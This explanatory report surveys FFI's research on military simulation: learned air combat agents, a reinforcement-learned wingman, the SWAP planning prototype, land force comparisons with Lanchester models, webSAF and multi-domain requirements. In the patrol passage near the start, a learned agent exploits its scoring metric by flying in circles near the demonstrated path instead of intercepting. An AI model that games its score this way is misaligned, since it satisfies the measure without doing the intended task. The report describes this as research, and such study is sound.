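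Gorton and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty could be seen as hard-coding the result they wanted. They answered that a good score needs fine-tuning and that using radar is part of doctrine anyway. That is reasonable, but an expert still has to say which parts of the behaviour matter, and that knowledge goes into the score instead of the rules.

Learning the feint took 44 hours on one desktop computer and used almost 92 days of simulated flying. With 16 copies of NGTS running at once on a small cluster, it took about 17 hours, and three separate runs all produced satisfactory networks. In the report's example, red still turned back towards the enemy somewhat too early.

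In the patrol scenario, red learned to fly in circles. The demonstration stayed near red's starting point, so a circling aircraft was never very far from the demonstrated path. An aircraft that flew towards the enemy matched the demonstration at first but then strayed further from it, so it scored worse even though it had learned the first step of the right behaviour. The researchers therefore gave the early part of the flight more weight, halving the weight for every 60 seconds of simulated time. After 23 hours of computing and 125 days of simulated flying, red approached and turned away much as it should.

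However, it never made the final interception and kept flying in ellipses. Gorton and colleagues traced this to two missing nodes. The new weighting may be part of the reason they were missing. An error ten minutes into the flight counts only 1/1,024 as much as one at the start, and the scenario lasts about 27 minutes, so learning the ending would have barely reduced the weighted error.

As in VR-Forces, identical behaviour could get different scores. When NGTS ran much faster than real time, it sometimes lagged, and the recorded positions got the wrong time stamps. The group later found that NGTS was reliable on the cluster only up to four times real time, but they had run the experiments at eight times. They concluded that NGTS was not well suited to their future work on machine learning.

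The score also worked only if the aircraft started exactly where the demonstrator had. Gorton and colleagues tried to remove this limitation by comparing events, such as turning away from the target or launching a missile, instead of positions. They turned each flight into a string of letters, one per event, and counted the changes needed to make one string match the other. This gave poor results, and they ran out of time to develop it.

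Learning had not yet saved FFI any effort. In both the follower experiment and the air combat scenarios, the researchers had to write the behaviour by hand before the computer could learn it. That is a sensible way to test a method, but learning would save effort only if it used recordings of real pilots or soldiers whose behaviour nobody has yet modelled. Any gain in realism would also require such recordings, since a copy of a hand-written model can hardly be more lifelike than the original. At TNO, Burger, Schadd and de Reus (2022) used imitation learning on observations of human players in military simulators in *Data-Driven Behavior Modeling of an Army Ground-Based Air Defense System (AGBADS)*.

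### A neural network learns to fly in formation

FFI then built a faster simulator, the Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD), which Strand and colleagues presented in 2023. It includes a simple air combat simulation that leaves out details such as gravity and air pressure to run faster. LEAD uses Gymnasium, a standard interface that lets researchers plug in ready-made learning algorithms. It can also connect to other military simulators, and it gives every message a simulation time, which avoids the time-stamp problem in NGTS.

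In the first experiment, a wingman learned by trial and error, without demonstrations, to keep a given position relative to a lead aircraft. Every second, a small neural network received four numbers: the distance and direction to the desired position, and that position's speed and course. It returned a course and speed for the wingman. Both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, and the lead aircraft flew straight ahead.

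The reward at each step was

r = exp(−a × d²)

where d is the distance to the desired position in metres and a is 5 × 10⁻⁷. The reward is about 0.97 at 250 metres and 0.61 at one kilometre, but less than 0.00001 at five kilometres. A wingman who starts far away therefore gets almost no sign that he is flying in the right direction. In the run that Strand and colleagues describe, he earned practically nothing for the first 250 or so updates of the network, then improved steadily until about update 2,200. By then he had flown for 1,290 simulated hours in 4 hours 18 minutes, or 300 times faster than real time. NGTS had managed about 50 times on a similar desktop computer.

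The researchers then tested the finished network in 9,000 ten-minute flights with random starting positions. The wingman got within 250 metres of its place in 7,597 of them, or 84 percent. In some of the failed flights it may have started too far away, since the starting distance strongly affected how long it needed. It could also hold formation most of the time when the lead aircraft turned, although the lead had never turned in training.

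Training was much less dependable. About half of the runs produced a wingman that seemed to have learned nothing, even with settings that had worked before. Strand and colleagues thought the network's random starting values might be one cause. A developer can discard the failed versions, so an instructor would never encounter them, but each failed run takes hours of computing. Training might fail more often on a harder task.

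The network is also much harder to check than a behaviour tree. It has only 64 nodes between its inputs and outputs, but these have 384 connections, and no single connection corresponds to a rule such as "slow down when close". The researchers have to fly the wingman in many situations to find out what it will do. That works for formation flying, where success can be measured in metres. It would be harder for a decision with no such measure, such as when to break off an attack.

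### From the laboratory to the training simulator

Most researchers in the field have accepted the loss of readability. In their 2024 survey, Gorton, Strand and Brathen grouped the published work on learned air combat behaviour into 24 studies and found that three-quarters used neural networks. In 2020, a learned agent in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, beat an expert human pilot in a simulated dogfight. Developers in the same programme later let an agent control a modified F-16 in flight.

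The survey nevertheless considered dogfighting agents not very relevant to current air combat, in which aircraft increasingly fight beyond visual range. Fewer than half of the studies covered such fights. Only half included weapons, and few let the agent decide when to use its radar. The survey recommended more work on long-range combat and on agents that cooperate, since fighter pilots do not operate alone. It also recommended dividing behaviour into levels, so that one model chooses between, for example, attack and defence, and others carry out the choice.

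Its last recommendation was to use common simulators and test scenarios. No simulator appeared in more than three of the studies, which makes the results difficult to compare and the agents difficult to move between simulators. A training simulator may describe the situation in another format, accept other commands or model the aircraft's flight differently, so an agent that flew well in the laboratory may fly badly there. *Modeling Air Combat Behavior for Simulation-Based Pilot Training*, a closely related survey on FFI's website, also describes moving agents between simulators as a significant challenge, along with getting them to learn tactics, weapons and sensors reliably in varied scenarios. LEAD's connection to other simulators should make this easier, but in the 2023 work FFI had used that connection only to display the aircraft in VR-Forces.

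Even a reliable agent would not suit every kind of training. In a study cited by the survey, Källström and colleagues asked 25 pilots what they wanted from simulated aircraft. For basic training, the pilots said it was essential that the aircraft behave the same way every time, which a hand-written script already provides. They wanted challenging opponents only for practising procedures and missions, and on missions the opponents also had to follow doctrine.

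## What are the simulations used for?

FFI uses simulations to study how computers could support military planning, to compare possible future forces and to develop new ways of operating. Officers still make most of the decisions in the established uses, and the systems that automate more of the work are mostly prototypes.

### Planning a battalion operation

Cadets at the Norwegian Military Academy have used simulations to learn tactics and planning since 2010. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) describes a course in which groups of ten spend four days planning a battalion operation. Each group uses traditional methods to choose a course of action, which is one possible plan for carrying out the mission. The group then has 10 to 12 hours to play out the plan in Steel Beasts, a commercial simulator that runs in real time and represents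 individual vehicles. The other groups help by operating units and playing the enemy.

This works well in a course, where the instructors care more about the cadets' method than their solution. A staff in a real operation would probably not have the time or the people to do it. FFI therefore built a prototype called SWAP (Simulation-supported Wargaming for Analysis of Plans), which lets planners sketch a course of action in a web browser and simulate it without operators.

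SWAP builds on the autonomous battalion simulation and its command agents. The planner draws arrows on a digital map to give each unit its tasks. A unit can move quickly or cautiously, seize an area, support another unit by fire, breach an obstacle or wait. The planner can also draw phase lines, where units wait for each other before continuing. In principle, the planner can give a task to any level from a platoon to the whole battalion, but the user manual warned that a battalion-level task would crash the system.

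The agents turn these tasks into instructions for the simulator, and FFI's route planner suggests the routes. Another tool marks positions that overlook much of a target area and are close to cover. It uses only terrain height, so the planner has to check whether trees block the view.

The planner still decides which units attack, where and in what order. Seehuus and colleagues contrast SWAP with more active systems, including one that simulates many variations of a plan and recommends the best.

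### The cadet experiment

In February 2019, 52 final-year cadets planned two battalion operations in a fictitious scenario, one with SWAP and one with a large paper map, plastic overlays and wooden pieces. They worked in 16 groups of three and one group of four. Nine groups used the paper map first and eight used SWAP first, so that practice from the first session would not always benefit the same method.

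The cadets had received the brigade's order two days earlier. In each two-hour session, a group had to prepare a short briefing that recommended one course of action and presented several alternatives. The cadets had half an hour to practise with SWAP beforehand. They planned against a single enemy course of action, which the researchers had scripted in the simulator.

Each cadet filled in a questionnaire after each session and another at the end comparing the two methods. The researchers also collected spoken comments and the briefings. The feedback was generally positive, and the cadets learned to use all the functions fairly easily. They used the simulations in their briefings to discuss losses and supplies. One group, for example, found that a plan led to heavy losses among the engineers, and recommended keeping them behind another unit until they reached the minefields.

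However, the simulation ran only about seven times faster than real time. At that speed, a 14-hour operation would take two hours to simulate, as long as the whole session. The cadets could not simulate several plans and still finish their briefing, although comparing plans was one of the main reasons for building SWAP. They also wanted to simulate a plan in steps and use the results to decide what to do next, but SWAP returned every unit to its starting position when they went back to planning.

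The simulation also left out some important parts of a battle. Artillery had no effect, and a unit could drive straight through a minefield. Engineers breached an obstacle by waiting beside it for an hour. FFI had not thoroughly validated the models for combat and supplies, so the cadets could not tell whether the losses were realistic. The group with the vulnerable engineers may still have found a real weakness in its plan, but it would have needed to check this another way.

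The experiment could not show whether SWAP leads to better plans. The researchers told the cadets that testing SWAP mattered more than producing a good briefing, which Seehuus and colleagues admitted made the comparison "somewhat unfair". They also designed the study to test hypotheses about analytical and intuitive decision-making, but those analyses were not ready for their 2020 report. The suggestions for improvement came from novices, and experienced planners might have wanted different changes.

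### Comparing land forces

FFI has more experience of using simulated forces for defence analysis. In autumn 2010, it used semi-automated forces for the first time to compare whole land forces. Hoff, Evensen and colleagues (2012), in *Simulation in Support of Army Structure Analysis*, describe how officers and scientists tested five alternatives for Norway:

- Three mechanised forces, one of which was the existing force
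- A light force with portable anti-tank weapons and more units in place of the heavy mechanised ones
- A dispersed force that relied on communication networks and long-range precision weapons

Each alternative faced the same opponent, a mechanised infantry brigade with similar technology and training. The battles covered defence, attack and delaying operations. Each experiment involved 16 to 20 people and usually lasted four to five hours. The two sides planned separately, and neither knew exactly where the other would be.

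The players gave orders to platoons in Mōsbē, a simulator with an interface like a strategy game. The software moved the vehicles and calculated the results of their fire. It sometimes made units drive off or start shooting without orders, and it did not warn players when their units came under attack. Umpires decided some duels themselves when they thought the simulator's model was inadequate.

Hoff and colleagues ranked the five forces but did not include the order in their paper. They did report that, in certain situations, a force could use a small number of expensive long-range weapons to weaken the enemy, while cheaper short-range weapons provided most of the firepower. They had also expected forces with a wider range of capabilities to perform better than their size alone would suggest, but found no significant effect. They concluded that the simulations were not precise enough to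 distinguish forces with small or moderate differences in their range of capabilities.

The researchers also put data from the battles into a Lanchester model, a set of equations for how two sides wear each other down. Blue's losses follow

dB_i/dt = −Σ_j α_ji × R_j

and Red's follow the same equation with the sides swapped. Here B_i is the number of blue units of type *i*, R_j is the number of red units of type *j*, and α_ji is the rate at which one such red unit destroys those blue units. Suppose each side has only one type of tank, and the two types are equally effective. If 50 blue tanks fight 40 red ones until one side has none left, the equations give Blue √(50² − 40²) = 30 survivors. Blue has lost 20 tanks and destroyed 40.

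The model could use rates from the simulated battles to quickly evaluate a series of mechanised forces of different sizes and costs. It fitted the battles closely, even when the rates came from a force of a very different size. The fit was close partly because the researchers measured losses against the total weighted number of units left in the battle instead of against time. They noted that this makes the model and the simulation agree more closely for the most important units.

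Hoff and colleagues repeated the first battle at the end of the series and got the same overall outcome, but with different losses. Smaller simulations in VBS2, which represented small terrain features better, broadly supported the main conclusions but gave different ratios of losses. They therefore considered the method valid for ranking forces but not for predicting the outcome of a battle. A ranking could still be wrong if the simulator favoured one type of force. Mōsbē favoured long-range weapons, partly because vehicles had few places to hide.

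FFI combined the results with estimates of cost and how many troops Norway could train. In the project's final report, FFI (2012) concluded that several alternative land forces could meet the operational requirements, so the government had more than one acceptable choice.

### Fewer operators with webSAF

FFI used Mōsbē until 2014. It then ran a few similar wargames in GESI, the simulator that the Norwegian Army uses to train commanders and staffs. The most recent of these wargames was for a 2017 review of the land forces. Both simulators had simple behaviour models, so operators had to spend much of their time on small details. GESI also needed many operators.

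FFI developed webSAF to reduce this work. It is a web interface for two-sided wargames, in which officers command forces simulated in VBS and VR-Forces. Version 1.0, from June 2019, had three roles:

| Role | What the officer decides | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre commander | Where platoons and squads should move, attack or defend | Moves and fights with the individual soldiers and vehicles |
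| Joint fires commander | Which requests for artillery to accept, which units fire and how much ammunition they use | Carries out the fire mission |
| Air defence commander | Which aircraft to engage, with which launcher and when | Detects aircraft and lists the launchers that can reach them |

Officers see only the enemies that their own units have spotted. When a squad meets the enemy, its commander receives a message with the enemy's direction, distance and number, and the squad's response, such as pulling back into cover. FFI intended its battle-drill library to make these responses realistic.

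In small tests with up to four operators on each side, webSAF controlled about 1,000 soldiers, vehicles and other entities in total. Evensen and colleagues reported that users found webSAF easy to learn, but that the simulation needed more calibration, validation and testing. They also wanted to log which orders and drills the units were following.

Simulations with more detailed behaviour can still give inaccurate results. Evensen and colleagues pointed out that simulations of individual soldiers and vehicles tend to produce higher losses than real battles. Real soldiers may take cover, hesitate or not fire at all, and several may shoot at the same target. A simulation could show that more tanks would help in a scenario, but not how many Norway would need to win with a given probability.

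*Wargaming Evolved* (Evensen, Martinussen and colleagues, 2019) concluded that simulated forces could carry out battle drills and lower-level tactics fairly realistically, but that AI had not replaced human leaders at higher levels of command.

### Developing a new procedure

FFI also uses wargames and simulations to develop operational concepts, such as a new procedure or a new way of organising command. *Enabling Multi-Domain Operations Through Wargames, Simulation, and Live Exercises* (Evensen, Holhjem and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that begins with a wargame, usually a structured discussion among officers and other experts. Once the idea is detailed enough, officers try it in a simulation, where they must act in real time and deal with delays and misunderstandings. Automated simulations can then test specific hypotheses before the armed forces try parts of the concept in live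 exercises. If a problem appears at any stage, the concept can return to an earlier one.

FFI and the armed forces worked on a procedure for a coordinated missile attack on ships by air and naval forces. Officers discussed and revised the existing procedure while FFI built the simulation. About a year into the project, the officers carried out the simulated attack once a day for two days in FFI's battle lab. Software controlled the enemy and some of the friendly forces, and the officers commanded the rest through the command systems they use in real operations.

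Live exercises a few months later showed how much the procedure depended on the command arrangements, so the Air Force and Navy developed an alternative arrangement. Officers tried the old and new arrangements once each in a second simulation, 29 months into the project. By 2025, the procedure was being evaluated as operational doctrine.

This is the clearest published example of FFI taking a concept from discussion through simulation to live exercises. The armed forces could also test parts of the procedure with real equipment, so they did not have to rely on the simulation alone. The behaviour models had a limited role because the officers made the decisions being studied.

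### A few realistic battles or many automated ones

With one run of each command arrangement, the officers could find problems and explain their decisions, but they could not measure which arrangement worked better. One side may have been lucky, or the players may have learned from the first run. FFI can usually complete only one or two such runs a day because they must run in or close to real time.

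Suppose one arrangement succeeds in 60 percent of battles and another in 50 percent. An analyst would need nearly 400 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. At two runs a day, that would take more than a year.

A fully automated simulation can run hundreds or thousands of times, often much faster than real time. But the software then has to make all the decisions, including the commanders', and represent how they communicate. Evensen and colleagues suggest turning successful decisions from earlier wargames and simulations into rules or behaviour trees.

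This would give the automated commanders tactics that officers have used. However, after only a few runs it is hard to tell a good decision from a lucky one. An automated commander may also repeat a decision in circumstances where an officer would change the plan. A thousand runs would then show precisely how well the rule performs, but not necessarily how well a human commander would. The comparison could also be unfair if the rules suited one force better than the other.

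In 2025, FFI itself still made limited use of automated runs to test hypotheses about concepts. For later work, Evensen and colleagues wanted to have officers explore a concept and then use automated runs to test what they found. They also suggested that large language models could be used to propose enemy behaviour and translate plans into tasks for simulated units, with experts checking the results.

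### Simulating every domain

Norway and its NATO allies are moving towards multi-domain operations, which coordinate military activity on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace with non-military activity. This makes unit behaviour harder to model, because a unit may have to respond to threats from several domains and time its actions to fit with those of units in other domains. *Requirements for Simulation of the Future Operating Environment and Multi-Domain Operations* (Evensen, Hvinden and colleagues, 2024) sets out what FFI would need from a simulator.

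The simulation must represent at least 10,000 entities at once, including individual soldiers, vehicles and civilians. In the webSAF tests, each operator handled about 125 entities. At that ratio, 10,000 entities would need 80 operators. The real number would depend on how many of the entities were civilians and how much the software could do without orders.

FFI requires basic behaviour models for moving, attacking, defending and suppressing an enemy in every domain. The models must be able to deliver an effect on a target at a specified time, so that, for example, a cyberattack and an air strike can happen together. Simulated civilians need models of everyday life. FFI lists the basic models as something the simulator "must" have, and AI-based behaviour, in which units make decisions based on what they perceive and adjust their goals, as something it "should" have.

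Unlike SWAP, which simulated whole units, the simulator must represent vehicles and soldiers individually. Evensen and colleagues argued that statistical models of whole units would be hard to calibrate for new technology, since nobody has data on losses from real operations with it. They also expected future forces to spread out more and to combine units in new ways during an operation. Detailed models bring back the problem of odd individual behaviour, which SWAP had avoided.

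A simulator must also balance the level of detail between domains. If it represents aircraft much better than ground forces, for example, an apparent advantage for air power may come from the models rather than the aircraft. Most available simulators were developed mainly for one of the traditional services, and few include models of space or cyberspace.

FFI then compared a set of available simulators with its requirements. *Simulation of multi-domain operations for experimentation and analysis* (Evensen, Hvinden and colleagues, 2025) reported that no simulator met every requirement and recommended testing the simulators more thoroughly in relevant scenarios. FFI was still testing promising candidates when Evensen and colleagues described the missile procedure later in 2025. In 2024, they had acknowledged that FFI might need an interim solution. NATO is planning a simulator for all domains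 but did not expect to have it before 2030.

Muurmans, Bezemer and Toubman (2025), of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, also wrote in *A Computer-Assisted Multi-Domain Operations Wargaming Concept* that simulation was developing more slowly than the concept of multi-domain operations. FFI is still working out what the concept would mean for Norway. In *How to improve the Armed Forces' capabilities for multi-domain operations?*, Malerud, Farsund and Nergaard (2026) analysed how it might affect the armed forces' effectiveness and what researchers still need to find out.
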